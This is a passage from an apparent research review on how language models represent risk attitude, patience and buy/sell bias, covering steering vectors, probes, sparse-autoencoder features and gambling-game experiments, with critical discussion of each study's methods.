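In the last test, the researchers steered the model at the final layer while it completed sentences such as "I think cheating on an exam". Steering towards risk with the chain's vector produced more phrases like "slightly risky" and "a minor offense", while steering towards caution produced more phrases like "never right". This could reflect moral leniency rather than tolerance of risk. The certainty-equivalent vector sometimes had the opposite of the intended effect. With that vector, the model called riding a motorcycle "absolutely amazing" when steered towards caution and "rewarding but risky" when steered towards risk.

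### The topic of risk and the attitude to it

The word-list vector barely changed Gemma's gambles, but it did change the ratings, and with negative steering it changed them more than the certainty-equivalent vector did. We would expect this if the word-list vector represents the topic of risk rather than willingness to take risks. Only a few of the listed words, such as "daring" and "prudence", describe an attitude. The lists also separate "loss" from "gain", which mixes in a contrast between bad and good outcomes.

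A more mundane explanation is that isolated words are a poor match for a prompt about gambles. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, provide better evidence. They steered four open-weight models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and compared every effect with that of random directions. In the two behavioural tasks, the models chose how many cards to flip or how many times to pump a balloon, and going further brought more reward but a greater risk of loss. The models also answered two personality and risk questionnaires.

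Directions built from descriptions of people, such as someone who puts a big share of their income into a volatile stock, changed the questionnaire answers in 31 of 40 combinations of method, model and questionnaire. They changed behaviour in none of the 40 combinations that used a game instead, so a direction can make a model describe itself as a risk-taker without making it take more risks. Directions built from the models' own choices in the games changed behaviour in the games but not the questionnaire answers. The descriptions are about risk-takers and not just about risk, so confusing the topic with the attitude doesn't fully explain this mismatch.

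Directions built from explicit instructions, such as to flip as many cards as possible, changed both. But when Kocielnik and colleagues removed the parts of these directions that matched superficial cues, mainly words for large quantities, only 32% of the effect on behaviour remained. When the riskier choice in a game is also the larger number, a direction that represents large quantities can be mistaken for one that represents risk attitude.

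A model can also represent a fact that matters to human risk-taking without that representation affecting its bets. People tend to take more risk after losses on paper and less after losses they have settled. Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, found a direction in Gemma 3 4B that separates settled outcomes from paper ones, including in prompts they hadn't used to build it. They steered the model along this direction on 648 prompts that asked for a wager of up to 1,000 Swiss francs. The median change in the wager was zero at every steering strength, and the mean wager rose by 7 to 15 francs whether they steered forwards or backwards.

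This null result has limits. Steering also barely changed the model's answer when asked directly whether an outcome was settled, so the intervention may have been too weak to change anything. The unsteered models didn't reproduce the human pattern either, so their bets may not have depended on whether an outcome was settled, in which case steering would have had no effect on them.

In some settings, though, directions tied to the vocabulary of risk can drive choices. *Interim research report: mechanisms of awareness* describes training a model to make risky choices by changing just one feed-forward block. The change amounted to adding a single vector, which lay close to the vectors the model uses to output words like "safe" and "risky". The vector may have affected choices because the prompts described the options in those words.

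### A dial for buying and selling

In finance, a model's general attitude can affect a lot of decisions at once. Park, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Your AI, On a Dial*, studied whether one neuron could control the tendency to recommend buying or selling. They gave five open-weight models equal amounts of good and bad news about each of 427 stocks and required a decision to buy or sell, with no option to hold. Their bias score is

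(buys − sells) / (buys + sells)

A score of 0 means an even split, and Qwen3-8B's score of 0.575 means that it chose to buy 79% of the time.

A neuron here is one entry in the list of numbers inside a feed-forward block. Each neuron writes to the residual stream along its own fixed direction, so in a standard block, adding a constant to one neuron is the same as steering along that direction. Park and colleagues looked for neurons where a small change shifts the model's score for "buy" relative to "sell". They then calibrated each candidate on half of the stocks, tested it on the other half, and kept the one that produced scores closest to the targets.

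In all five models, turning the chosen neuron up or down moved the bias steadily in one direction. These are the results of setting it to neutral:

| Model | Bias before | Bias after | Decisions changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.575 | −0.010 | 29.6% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.623 | −0.026 | 32.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 0.095 | 0.010 | 21.1% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0% |
| Mistral Small 24B | −0.029 | −0.029 | 0% |

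Gemma and Mistral were already neutral, so their steering strength stayed at zero. For Qwen and Llama, nearly every changed decision went from buy to sell. DeepSeek's share of buys fell by only about 4 percentage points, but 21.1% of its decisions changed, so most of the changes cancelled out. DeepSeek writes out its reasoning before answering, and a small disturbance can change the course of a long chain of reasoning.

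The dial doesn't make a model ignore the news. Park and colleagues varied the mix from all bad to all good and fitted the curve

bias = tanh(k(x − δ))

where x is the balance of the news, δ is the balance at which the model is evenly split, and k is how strongly it reacts. Setting Qwen to neutral moved δ from −0.346 to 0.019, while k changed only from 1.81 to 1.98. Before the adjustment, in other words, the news had to be clearly bad before Qwen was undecided.

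Prompts were much less reliable. Telling the models about their measured tendencies reduced Qwen's bias only to 0.492, flipped Llama's to −0.546, and made Mistral, which had been neutral, buy every time. Ordinary steering vectors controlled the bias about as well as the neuron did, but they caused a few significant losses on general benchmarks, and the neuron caused none.

The neuron probably isn't dedicated to "bullishness". The search selected it for being controllable, and several other neurons in Qwen did almost as well, with calibration errors of 0.048 and 0.054 against 0.038 for the selected neuron. The neutral setting also depends on the task. When Qwen had to search through earnings calls before deciding, the neutral setting was −34.4 instead of −11.4. At −34.4, Qwen put 88% more emphasis on downside information in its search queries.

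### A feature for caution

Park and colleagues did not vary how risky the stocks were, so their direction may be unrelated to risk attitude. *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM* (Chen, Didisheim and colleagues, 2025) steers risk aversion and optimism with separate features. Its November 2026 revision uses a sparse autoencoder with 131,072 features on Gemma-2-9B, the model Zhu and colleagues also steered.

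To find features related to economics, Chen and colleagues had another model write short texts on 46 topics and matched each feature to the topic that activated it most strongly and selectively. This left 7,278 features. For risk aversion, they picked one that a public database labels "avoidance and caution in various contexts".

They then asked Gemma to choose between US Treasuries and a fund tracking the S&P 500, a broad index of US stocks. Strengthening the feature smoothly raised the probability of choosing Treasuries. Asking Gemma or GPT-5.5 to be "10%" or "20%" more risk-averse produced abrupt jumps instead. Part of this contrast arises because the researchers chose steering strengths to produce evenly spaced probabilities, and a prompt can't be varied continuously.

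Prompting the model to be 100% more risk-averse also altered features for unrelated topics, in one case about half as much as it altered the features for risk aversion. This sometimes led to mistakes. When Gemma chose between two equally risky projects, one worth $12 million and the other $7 million, a strong enough instruction made it pick the $7 million one, which steering with the feature never did.

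That test is also evidence against a simpler explanation of the main result, that the feature just promotes the answer "2", which was the option for Treasuries. In the test, the better project was option 1, and steering didn't move the model away from it. This isn't conclusive, because steering that would change a close decision may not change one where the model gives one answer a very high probability.

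A feature found through texts about risk aversion changed a choice, while the word-list vector and the descriptions of risk-takers mostly didn't. The wording of the options may explain this. The prompt calls the fund "higher risk" and Treasuries "low risk", so a tendency to avoid anything labeled risky would be enough to change the choice. Zhu and colleagues' gambles give only odds and amounts, so steering the caution feature on them, with the options in both orders, would show whether it responds to risk itself or to the word "risk".

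### Is optimism the same as tolerance of risk?

Optimism is a belief about how likely the good outcomes are, while risk tolerance is how much uncertainty a person accepts given those beliefs. A single choice often can't separate the two. Someone with square-root utility, as in the earlier example, values a coin flip for $100 at $25, so they would take a sure $40 instead. They would switch to the gamble if they stopped minding risk, which would raise their certainty equivalent to $50, or if they came to believe the chance of winning was 70%, which would raise it to $49.

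The dial in Park and colleagues' study has the same ambiguity. An optimist needs less good news before buying a stock, but so may someone who minds risk less. Selling isn't clearly the safe option either, because it reduces risk for an investor who owns the stock but adds risk for one who has to borrow it to sell. The prompt doesn't specify which applies.

Varying the riskiness of the stocks would help distinguish a direction for risk tolerance from one for optimism. Buchanan and Foster's utility formula is μ − β(σ² + μ²), where μ is the expected return, σ is the standard deviation and β is risk aversion. Consider a calm stock with a standard deviation of 10% and a volatile one with 30%, both with an expected return of 5%. If β is 0.005, raising the expected return to 7% adds about 1.9 to the value of each stock. Lowering β from 0.0075 to 0.0025 adds 0.6 to the value of the calm stock and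 4.6 to that of the volatile one. Steering along an optimism direction should therefore change both values about equally, while steering along a risk-tolerance direction should mostly change the value of the volatile stock.

Chen and colleagues' experiments suggest that the two can be separate inside a model. They controlled optimism with a different feature, one for positive sentiment, and had Gemma classify 2.1 million Reuters news alerts as good or bad for a company's stock. Without steering, Gemma classified 67.6% of them as good, although 48.7% preceded a rise in the stock's price during the next trading session. Steering moved the share classified as good smoothly between 58.4% and 77.4%. Reducing optimism also slightly improved a simulated trading strategy, raising its Sharpe ratio, which measures return relative to risk, from 4.24 to 4.51.

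The two features were used for different tasks, but their effects may overlap. The sentiment feature might also make Gemma choose stocks over Treasuries, and the caution feature might make it interpret the news more pessimistically. Chen and colleagues don't report testing each feature on the other task. If each affected only its own task, that would be good evidence that the model represents optimism and caution separately.

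Some behavioural evidence suggests that a positive mood can change a model's risky choices without changing its stated beliefs. In *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong*, Zheng (2026) showed models irrelevant images before they chose between a safe asset and a risky one. Positive images raised the share of risky choices by 16.8 percentage points but barely changed the models' estimates of the probability that the risky asset was good. This looks more like greater willingness to take the risk than like optimism. But Kocielnik and colleagues found that models' self-reports and behaviour can respond to different directions, and the same may be true of the probabilities models state and the probabilities that drive their choices.

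## How is patience represented, and is it separate from risk and generosity?

Patience is hard to separate from attitude to risk, because money promised for next year might never arrive. A model that takes $100 today over $125 in a year may be impatient, or it may treat the later payment as risky. Some researchers have found directions for patience, while others have found that a direction for risk attitude also changes how long a model will wait.

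### Patient on one test, impatient on another

Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, gave a standard questionnaire to two models from Qwen3, a family of open-weight models from Alibaba. It has 27 choices between a smaller sum now and a larger one later. They told each model to answer as a 35-year-old with a stable job. The scoring assumes that a payment of A after D days is worth

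V = A / (1 + kD)

today, so a larger k means less patience. For a comparison group of people, k was about 0.013, which makes $100 in 30 days worth about $72 today. For the Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, k was 0.0025, and the same payment was worth $93. The 8-billion-parameter model had a k of 0.0016. On these numbers, the models discount the future five to eight times less steeply than people do.

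The researchers then retested the same models by keeping the immediate sum and the delay fixed and adjusting the later sum until the model's choice flipped. The smaller model's median k was now 0.018, which makes it less patient than people. When they asked it to reason before answering, it turned down $620 in a week for $31 today. *LLM economicus?* (2024), which used delays of up to 50 years, also reports that every model it tested discounted more steeply than people do. Whether language models are more patient than people therefore depends on the test.

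Rios-Sialer and colleagues did most of their other work on Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a version of the smaller model that answers without writing out its reasoning. They offered it a choice between $20,000 in six months and $100,000 to $500,000 in ten years. With no deadline, it chose the larger sum 96% of the time.

The researchers then told the model to choose whatever brought the most benefit within one, two or five years. Only the $20,000 arrives in time, but the model still chose the ten-year payment about half the time. This came from nearly always picking the option listed first, rather than from indifference between the payments. When the researchers swapped the order, the model chose the same payment in at most 6% of cases.

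Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 answered nearly all of these questions correctly. The researchers argue that the Claude models use a crude rule, taking the earlier payment whenever the deadline is under ten years. But the larger payment always arrived at exactly ten years, so this rule gives the same answers as correct reasoning. Changing the date of the larger payment would show whether the models use the rule or reason correctly.

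### Where a deadline becomes a choice

To find where the small model handles deadlines, Rios-Sialer and colleagues patched activations between 71 pairs of prompts. They also used probes and a faster method that estimates the effects of patching from gradients. The methods mostly pointed to layers 17 to 35. This range isn't very specific, since it covers the whole upper half of the model's 36 layers (numbered from 0). Those layers also carry unrelated information. For example, a probe in the same region can detect with 95% accuracy whether a chain of arithmetic contains a mistake.

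The attention block in layer 24 had the largest effect. Replacing its output with the output from the other prompt undid about 56% of the change in answer scores caused by switching prompts. In larger models, the effect seems to be spread across more components. Patching the most important attention block restored about 90% of the difference in the smallest Qwen3 models, but only 20 to 30% in those with 4 to 14 billion parameters. The researchers warn that the figures for the smallest models are unstable. If the trend is real, patience would be harder to trace to a single component in a frontier model.

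In one example, two prompts are identical except that one has an extra sentence setting a deadline of eight months. The model chooses $20,000 in six months with that sentence and $500,000 in ten years without it. Patching shows that the choice depends on the tokens of the deadline sentence and on the tokens about 30 positions later, where the model starts to write its choice. Attention has nearly all of its effect at the later position, so it seems to retrieve the deadline when the model is about to choose. Patching the residual stream barely affects the choice at layer 20 but completely reverses it by layer 24.

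The model represents how long a deadline is, not just whether it is short or long. The researchers recorded activations for 4,588 prompts with deadlines ranging from one second to five centuries, then used principal component analysis to find the directions along which the activations vary most. In the resulting plots, the deadlines fall in order of length along a curve rather than a straight line.

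They also report that the order flips from one part of the prompt to another, with short deadlines at the low end in some places and at the high end in others. They take this as evidence that the representation is unstable until the end of the prompt. However, the sign of a principal component is arbitrary, so if they ran the analysis separately at each position, the order could flip without any change in how the model represents deadlines.

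In this chat format, four tokens separate the user's turn from the model's: a marker that ends the user's message, a line break, a marker that starts the next message, and the word "assistant". At the first token, the activations are ordered by deadline, but those that lead to the short-term option overlap with those that lead to the long-term one. By the fourth, the two groups are separate. Rios-Sialer and colleagues conclude that, over these four tokens, attention in layers 18 to 24 turns a graded representation of the deadline into a preference for one of the two options.

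The plots don't fully support this account. At the fourth token, the two groups are already separate in the earliest layers. Within a prompt, information never moves from a higher layer to a lower one, even when it moves to a later token, so computation in layers 18 to 24 can't explain this early separation. It probably reflects something simpler, such as the deadline itself, which predicts the choice well when it is very short or very long. The patching results are better evidence that the choice forms in the middle layers.

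### Reading patience and steering it

The study's probe at layer 26 distinguished short-term options from long-term ones with 99.2% accuracy. The researchers used pairs of options such as "Firefighting and troubleshooting" and "Culture-building and capability development", which contain no time words. They put a question and one of its options in the user's message, then trained the probe on the activation at the option's last token.

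The model doesn't choose anything in this test, so the probe shows only that it represents whether a text is about the short or the long term. A very impatient model could represent that just as well. Some of the distinction comes from the vocabulary, since the probe is already about 80% accurate at layer 0. But the distinction isn't limited to those words, because the same probe is over 95% accurate on options that do mention times.

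To steer the model, Rios-Sialer and colleagues subtracted the mean activation for short-term options from the mean for long-term options at layer 26, scaled the result to length 1, and added multiples of it at other layers. Steering worked best at layers 19 to 22. They measured its effect on 20 questions as the average log-probability per token of the long-term answer minus that of the short-term answer. At layer 22 and a strength of 50, this difference rose from 0.17 to 1.39. They describe the increase of 1.22 as 3.4 times the odds of the long-term answer, since e^1.22 is about 3.4.

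The score is an average per token, so the factor of 3.4 doesn't mean that the model chose the long-term answer 3.4 times as often. The odds of a whole answer change by much more. If both answers were five tokens long, the odds would change by a factor of 3.4 to the fifth power, or roughly 450. But the model might be unlikely to write either answer on its own, so we can infer little about its behaviour even from this figure.

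The researchers also asked the model 13 open-ended questions, such as what a team should focus on during a major organisational challenge. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated the answers from −10 for short-term to +10 for long-term. Steering at layer 21 with a strength of 50 moved the average rating 2.7 points towards the long term or 2.9 points towards the short term. The model wrote about resilience and shared purpose when steered towards the long term, and about deadlines and immediate communication when steered towards the short term.

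At a strength of 60, the text became incoherent. That strength is roughly twice the average gap between long-term and short-term activations at layer 26, which is about 30. Rios-Sialer and colleagues suggest that the text degrades because a straight vector leaves the curve on which the model represents time. They may be right, but the incoherence is weak evidence for a curve, because strong steering also garbled the answers in Sun and Zhang's altruism experiment.

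They put more emphasis on the gap between the best layer for reading (26) and the best layers for steering (19 to 22). Layer 26 isn't much better for reading, though. Its 99.2% accuracy means one mistake on a test set of 120 options, and accuracy was already above 95%, or six mistakes at most, from about layer 17. Activations also tend to get longer in later layers, which makes a steering vector of fixed length relatively weak there.

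A second study, *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026), avoids the problem of length by scaling the steering strength to the typical activation at each layer. It reports that steering Gemma's preferences between tasks worked best at layer 23, while the probe generalised best at layer 32. This supports the idea of intervening before the layer where a preference is easiest to read, though the order is reversed in another Qwen3 model.

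### From written options to money

That model is Qwen3-32B, which has 64 layers. *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Mráz and Shenk, 2026), a workshop paper at the machine learning conference ICML, used the same model to test whether a direction derived from written options also changes choices about money. The two Qwen3 studies are not fully independent, because Shenk is an author of both and their prompts are similar.

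The patience direction is a difference of means computed from 400 questions, each with a short-term and a long-term option. In one question, about planning an initiative, the options are "What we can deliver in the next 30 days" and "What position we want in 10 years". On 100 new questions, the unsteered model chose the long-term option 76.8% of the time. Steering along the direction at layer 44 raised this to 93.1% with a strength of 128 and lowered it to 33.7% with −128. Steering with random vectors of the same length, perpendicular to the direction, changed the rate by at most 5.6 percentage points.

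Steering worked best at layer 44, but the same direction classified options best at layer 24, or at layer 32 when the options had no time words. In the smaller Qwen model, the best layer for steering instead came before the best layer for classifying.

For the money task, Mráz and Shenk asked the model to choose between one sum now and another after a delay. The later sum was between 1 and 100 times the immediate one, and the delay ranged from an hour to ten years. They also varied the size of both sums, which gave 768 questions at each steering strength.

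They summarised the answers as the ratio at which the model would be indifferent between the two payments. If A is the share of the tested range of ratios, measured on a logarithmic scale, in which the model takes the money now, this ratio is

m = 100^A

A model that always waits has an m of 1, and one that never waits has an m of 100. These are the results for layer 40, with m averaged over the delays:

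| Steering strength | Chose the later payment | Indifference ratio m |
|---|---|---|
| −128 | 36.3% | 8.34 |
| 0 | 54.7% | 2.67 |
| +128 | 80.4% | 1.12 |

The effect was largest at long delays. With positive steering, the model would wait ten years for about 1.8 times as much money, a return of roughly 6% a year, but with negative steering it wouldn't wait that long even for 100 times as much. Across the layers, m was 4.6 to 14.5 times as high with negative steering as with positive steering. For random vectors, this ratio ranged from 0.39 to 1.69, so they didn't move m consistently in one direction.

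This is the best evidence so far for a direction that affects patience. The money questions have a different format from the questions used to build the direction, and random vectors did not have the same effect. But the training options included phrases such as "in 10 years", so the direction may make the model choose whichever option is later, regardless of patience. Choices about paying money rather than receiving it would separate the two explanations. A patient person would rather pay $100 now than $150 in a year, while an impatient person may prefer to delay the payment. A direction for patience should therefore make the model choose to pay now, and a direction for later options should make it choose to pay in a year.

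The strongest steering also changes the model's activations a lot. In the test with written options, it added a vector 36 to 63% as long as a typical activation, compared with less than 8% at a strength of 16.

Mráz and Shenk also steered the model on 180 requests from TravelPlanner, a benchmark for planning trips of several days. The plans passed a larger share of common-sense checks with moderate steering towards the long term and a smaller share with steering towards the short term. The share also fell at +128, probably because the text became less coherent. The paper reports no results for random vectors on this test. Mráz and Shenk note that long-term options tend to be more abstract and systematic than short-term ones. Steering could therefore improve an itinerary by making the writing more systematic, without making the model more patient. Planning a trip also doesn't involve giving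 up something now for more later.

### A risk direction that also changes patience

In *Latent Neural Coupling of Risk and Time Preferences in LLMs Mirrors Human Biases*, Leng and Nguyen (2025) built a direction for risk attitude and then tested it on delay and sharing. They trained a linear probe on prompts that elicit risk-averse and risk-seeking answers, and found that projections onto a single direction order the models' lottery choices. Steering towards risk seeking made the models take more risks and lowered their discount rates, making them more patient. Steering towards risk aversion had the opposite effects.

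In the dictator game, the same steering had only a weak effect on selfishness, and the effect varied by model. Leng and Nguyen conclude that models represent social preferences largely separately from risk and time preferences. The published conference version is a one-page abstract without effect sizes, so it's unclear how the effect on giving compares in size with the effect on patience.

According to the title, the link between risk and time preferences mirrors human biases, which seems to contradict the abstract. The abstract states that more risk-averse people tend to be more patient, whereas steering a model towards risk aversion made it less patient. The models do resemble people in each bias separately, because they avoid risk and discount the future. The announcement of a later talk by Leng, *Latent Neural Coupling of Risk and Time Preferences in LLMs* (Metrics and Models, 2026),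 drops "Mirrors Human Biases" from the title and suggests that risk and patience are linked differently in models.

Evidence from people doesn't clearly support the reversal either. In the country data from Falk and colleagues, patience correlates with willingness to take risks, as it did under steering. Within countries, people with better cognitive skills are more patient and more willing to take risks, and women are on average less patient and less willing to take risks than men. The models look rather similar to people in this respect. The weak effect on dictator giving is also consistent with the country data, where altruism and trust form a separate group.

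However, a correlation across people is a different kind of evidence from the effect of steering. Cognitive ability might make the same people both patient and willing to take risks, even if neither trait affects the other. Steering changes one model's risk attitude and shows what else changes. To get the closest equivalent of the human correlation, researchers would measure many models, or one model with many personas, and check whether the more risk-averse ones are also more patient.

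### Why changing risk attitude could change discounting

Standard economics predicts some link between risk aversion and measured discount rates, even if a model represents risk and patience separately. Suppose a chooser doesn't mind waiting at all but thinks that a payment promised for next year has only a 90% chance of arriving. If the chooser is risk neutral, a later payment of y is as good as $100 today when

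0.9·y = 100

which gives a y of about $111. For a risk-averse chooser with square-root utility, the condition is

0.9·√y = √100

and y is about $123. A researcher who ignored the uncertainty would calculate annual discount rates of 11% and 23%, and would conclude that the risk-averse chooser is less patient.

The same thing can happen when the payment is certain. If 0.9 is the weight the chooser gives to next year's well-being, the equations and answers are the same. With square-root utility, each extra dollar adds less utility than the last, so it takes more of them to make up for the wait. A direction that changed only the shape of the utility function would therefore also change the measured discount rate.

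Researchers could remove the first effect by making today's payment as uncertain as the later one. To correct for the second, they could estimate the steered model's utility function from its lottery choices and use it to calculate the discount rate. If steering still changed the discount rate after both corrections, the direction would affect patience itself.

The link may also not hold for every model, since Cook and colleagues' risk vector changed discounting in Phi 4 but not in Gemma 3.

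### How many dimensions do the three preferences share?

The most informative experiment would build separate directions for risk, patience and generosity in one model, then measure the effect of steering with each on all three kinds of choice, giving nine results. Leng and Nguyen report all three results for the risk direction. Mráz and Shenk measured the effect of a patience direction on patience, but not on lotteries or giving. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* shows the effects of a generosity direction on risk and delay choices only as plots.

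The missing results matter because the link between risk and patience could run only one way. If a risk direction changes discounting but a patience direction doesn't change choices between lotteries that pay immediately, the explanation is probably the same as in the last example, where a delayed payment involves risk or the shape of the utility function affects the choice. If each direction changes the other kind of choice, a shared representation becomes more likely.

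Even then, the two directions could be different. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) describes vectors for five traits, including autonomy, persistence and handling of risk. The vectors were almost perpendicular, with no pairwise cosine similarity above 0.086, but steering with them shifted the same broad behaviour, which the paper calls agency. Kocielnik and colleagues note that directions can be separate at the layer where researchers add them and still depend on the same later processing. They also note that a general factor explains only part of human risk-taking, which varies between areas of life. There may therefore be no single risk attitude for patience to be linked to.

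Perpendicular directions don't guarantee independent information. Suppose every activation lies close to the line through (1, 1) and (2, 2). The directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular, but an activation's projection on one predicts its projection on the other.

This may explain a puzzling result from Rios-Sialer and colleagues. A probe for arithmetic mistakes was roughly perpendicular to their probe for short- and long-term text, yet the second probe could also detect mistakes, with 73% accuracy at layer 10. Because the probe is linear, an ordinary correlation between projections is enough to explain this, although they attribute it to an overlap between two curved surfaces.

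So angles alone can't settle how the preferences are arranged. There are at least four possibilities:

| Arrangement | Meaning | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| One line | All three preferences change along the same direction | Steering changes risk-taking, patience and giving in fixed proportions, and removal blocks all three changes |
| Small subspace | A few directions combine freely | Directions from many tasks reduce to a few, and subtracting each one does the opposite of adding it |
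| Cone | Mixtures of a few directions, with no negative amounts | Every mixture works when added, but subtracting it need not do the opposite |
| Curved surface | The best direction depends on where the activation already is | A vector built from short delays works poorly at long ones, and following the curve works better than going straight |

Leng and Nguyen's results are evidence against a single direction for all three preferences, because the effect on giving was weak and varied between models. The results are compatible with risk and patience sharing one direction and generosity having another, or with three directions that partly overlap.

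A cone is part of a subspace, so experiments that only add directions can't distinguish the two. A cone would produce the asymmetry in Sun and Zhang's altruism steering, but so could their model's low default giving.

An invented example shows why a curve makes steering harder. Suppose a model represents deadlines along a quarter circle, with seconds at (1, 0), a year at (0.7, 0.7) and centuries at (0, 1). The difference between centuries and seconds is (−1, 1). Adding half of this to the activation for seconds gives (0.5, 0.5), which points in the same direction as a year but is about 30% too short, so no deadline produces that activation. To stay on the curve, steering would have to start straight up from (1, 0) and gradually turn left.

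Rios-Sialer and colleagues describe a curve for deadlines in the prompt, but the model's willingness to wait may have a different shape. Mráz and Shenk's single vector, which steers along a straight line, moved choices in the expected direction in all seven layers they tested, although most of the effect came at long delays. Researchers could test whether patience itself is curved by building one vector from choices with delays of a few days and another from choices with delays of several years, then steering with each on both sets of choices. If patience lies on a straight line, the two vectors should work about equally well on both sets.

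## Does a direction found in one task work in another?

A direction for risk attitude should affect investment decisions as well as bets on a slot machine. If it works only on the task used to build it, it probably represents something about that task. Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025) report the most demanding test so far in the November 2026 revision of *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* They build directions from three gambling games and test each direction on the other games, with predictions fixed in advance. They use "addiction" only to mean a pattern of bets and don't claim that models feel cravings.

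### Three games that lose money

In each game, the model starts with $100 and loses an average of 10 cents for every dollar it bets, so its best strategy on average is to stop immediately. The slot machine pays triple the bet 30% of the time. In the investment game, the model can leave with its money or choose among three gambles, which offer a 50% chance of 1.8 times the bet, a 25% chance of 3.6 times or a 10% chance of 9 times. The mystery wheel has three zones that pay two, three or eight times the bet and a fourth that pays nothing. The prompt for this game ranks the paying zones but doesn't give their odds.

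On the slot machine, Lee and colleagues compared a fixed bet of $70 with a rule that let the model choose a bet of up to $70 each round. Llama-3.1-8B went bankrupt in 6% of games with the fixed bet and 82% when it chose its own bets. For Gemma-2-9B, the rates were 1% and 15%.

In a further experiment, Llama went bankrupt far more often when it could change its bet every round. It went bankrupt in 85% of those games, compared with 2% when the bet was always $70 and 5% when it chose one bet and kept it. Its average bet when it could change the amount was only $31, but it always bet again after its first loss, compared with 18% of the time under the fixed $70 bet, and its games lasted 16 rounds on average instead of one.

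The researchers attribute this to loss chasing, the attempt to win back lost money. However, the fixed rule also makes it much harder to continue. A model that loses $70 has $30 left and must then bet all of it or stop. If it can choose the amount, it can continue by betting a few dollars. In the comparison of 6% with 82%, Llama also placed a bet in only 56 of its 100 fixed-bet games, and Gemma in 21. The freedom to revise a bet clearly keeps these models playing a losing game, but the evidence that they are chasing losses is weaker.

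The models respond to advice to some extent. When the prompt included an explanation that stopping at once maximises expected value, the bankruptcy rate under free choice fell to 47% for Llama and zero for Gemma.

### Reading a bet before the model makes it

Lee and colleagues next tried to predict the bets from activations at layer 22, recorded just before each decision. They first subtracted whatever the balance and the round number could explain, because a $10 bet becomes a larger share of the balance as the money runs out. They then picked 200 sparse autoencoder features, fitted a linear regression on some games and tested it on others.

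Their measure of accuracy is R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. Each cell gives the value for Gemma and then for Llama:

| Game | Share of balance bet | Rise in that share after a loss | Betting at least half the balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slot machine | 0.17 / 0.11 | 0.06 / 0.11 | 0.05 / 0.04 |
| Investment | 0.20 / 0.27 | 0.01 / 0.02 | 0.01 / 0.31 |
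| Mystery wheel | 0.07 / 0.07 | 0.11 / 0.15 | −0.02 / 0.03 |

These values are modest, and which behaviour is easiest to read varies by game. Part of the signal also duplicates what an observer could see without looking inside the model. For Gemma's slot-machine bets, a simple log of the game gives an R² of 0.14, the features give 0.17, and the two together give 0.20. Against a much richer log, the features added 0.044 in tests on new games, but only 0.002 in tests on new game states.

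### Do the readouts carry over?

To compare the games, the researchers switched to a simpler target, whether a game ended in bankruptcy or a voluntary stop. They fitted a separate linear classifier for each game. In Gemma, the three resulting directions were almost perpendicular, with cosine similarities between −0.03 and 0.04.

In Gemma, the slot-machine classifier also separated bankruptcies from stops on the mystery wheel, with an AUC of 0.92. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen bankruptcy scores higher than a randomly chosen stop, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The other reported Gemma transfers ranged from 0.75 to 0.88. In Llama, the slot-machine classifier reached 0.65 to 0.75 on the investment game, but the reverse transfer was slightly worse than chance. Perpendicular directions therefore don't show that each game has its own representation of risk, because they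 can still make similar predictions, as with Rios-Sialer and colleagues' probes. Here the balance is a likely reason. Money runs low before a bankruptcy in every game, so a classifier that tracked only the balance would transfer well.

The sparse-feature regressions did much worse. When the researchers fitted one to loss chasing on the slot machine and applied it to the wheel, R² fell below zero, and transfer from the wheel to the slot machine also failed. R² can be negative even when the predictions contain useful information. Suppose the true values are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 and the predictions are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. The order is perfect, but R² is −12.5 because every prediction is too high. Lee and colleagues describe features that indicate risky play on the slot machine as indicating safe play on the wheel, which would be a real reversal. A correlation between predictions and outcomes would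 show how strong it is.

They also looked for a subspace that the games share. For each game, they subtracted the average activation before voluntary stops from the average before bankruptcies. They extracted one or two shared directions from two of the games and tested them on the third. These are the AUC values for Gemma, where random directions already reach 0.61 to 0.69:

| Game left out | One shared direction | Two shared directions |
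|---|---|---|
| Slot machine | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Investment | 0.74 | 0.60 |
| Mystery wheel | 0.52 | 0.91 |

Four of the six values beat the random range. But when the researchers removed the balance from the activations, Gemma's single shared direction fell to between 0.54 and 0.55, below random directions in every game. Most of what the games share in Gemma seems to be the amount of money left. Llama still had a weak common signal in two games. Its shared direction reached 0.66 on the slot machine and 0.67 on the wheel, against 0.59 and 0.57 for random directions, but it was no better than random on the investment game.

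### A direction made from the model's own bets

Steering gave clearer results than reading. Lee and colleagues predicted each bet from the balance and the round number, then ranked the rounds by how far the actual bet exceeded the prediction. Their direction is the average activation over the top quarter of rounds minus the average over the bottom quarter. They computed it without the games they later used for testing.

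They searched for the layers where this direction worked best and added it at six consecutive layers, 16 to 21 in Gemma and 14 to 19 in Llama. Steering strength ranged from −3 to 3, with one unit equal to 3% of the typical activation length at that layer. The residual stream carries each addition forward, so at maximum strength the six additions could total about half the length of a typical activation.

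Each extra unit of strength raised Gemma's average bet by 4.6 percentage points of its balance, more than four standard deviations above the average for 20 random directions. At a strength of 3, the effect on Llama was also about four standard deviations above random, but that comparison used only five random directions. Removing the direction lowered the average bet from 6.6% of the balance to 2.8% in Gemma, and from 21.1% to 15.9% in Llama.

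Steering along the direction from the sparse-feature readout had no clear effect on either model. The researchers conclude that the direction that reads risk differs from the one that sets the bet. But in an appendix experiment, they fitted the readout to raw activations instead of sparse autoencoder features, and steering along it did change Gemma's bets, from 3.4% of the balance at a strength of −2 to 20.6% at 3. That experiment had no random directions for comparison, but the effect per unit was almost three quarters as large as that of the successful direction. This suggests a simpler explanation, that the autoencoder step may be losing information that affects the bets, and reading and steering could use the same direction.

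The prompt also changed how well the direction worked. Asking Gemma to set itself a target made its bets respond about 31% more strongly to steering, while asking it to maximise its reward made them respond 39% less strongly.

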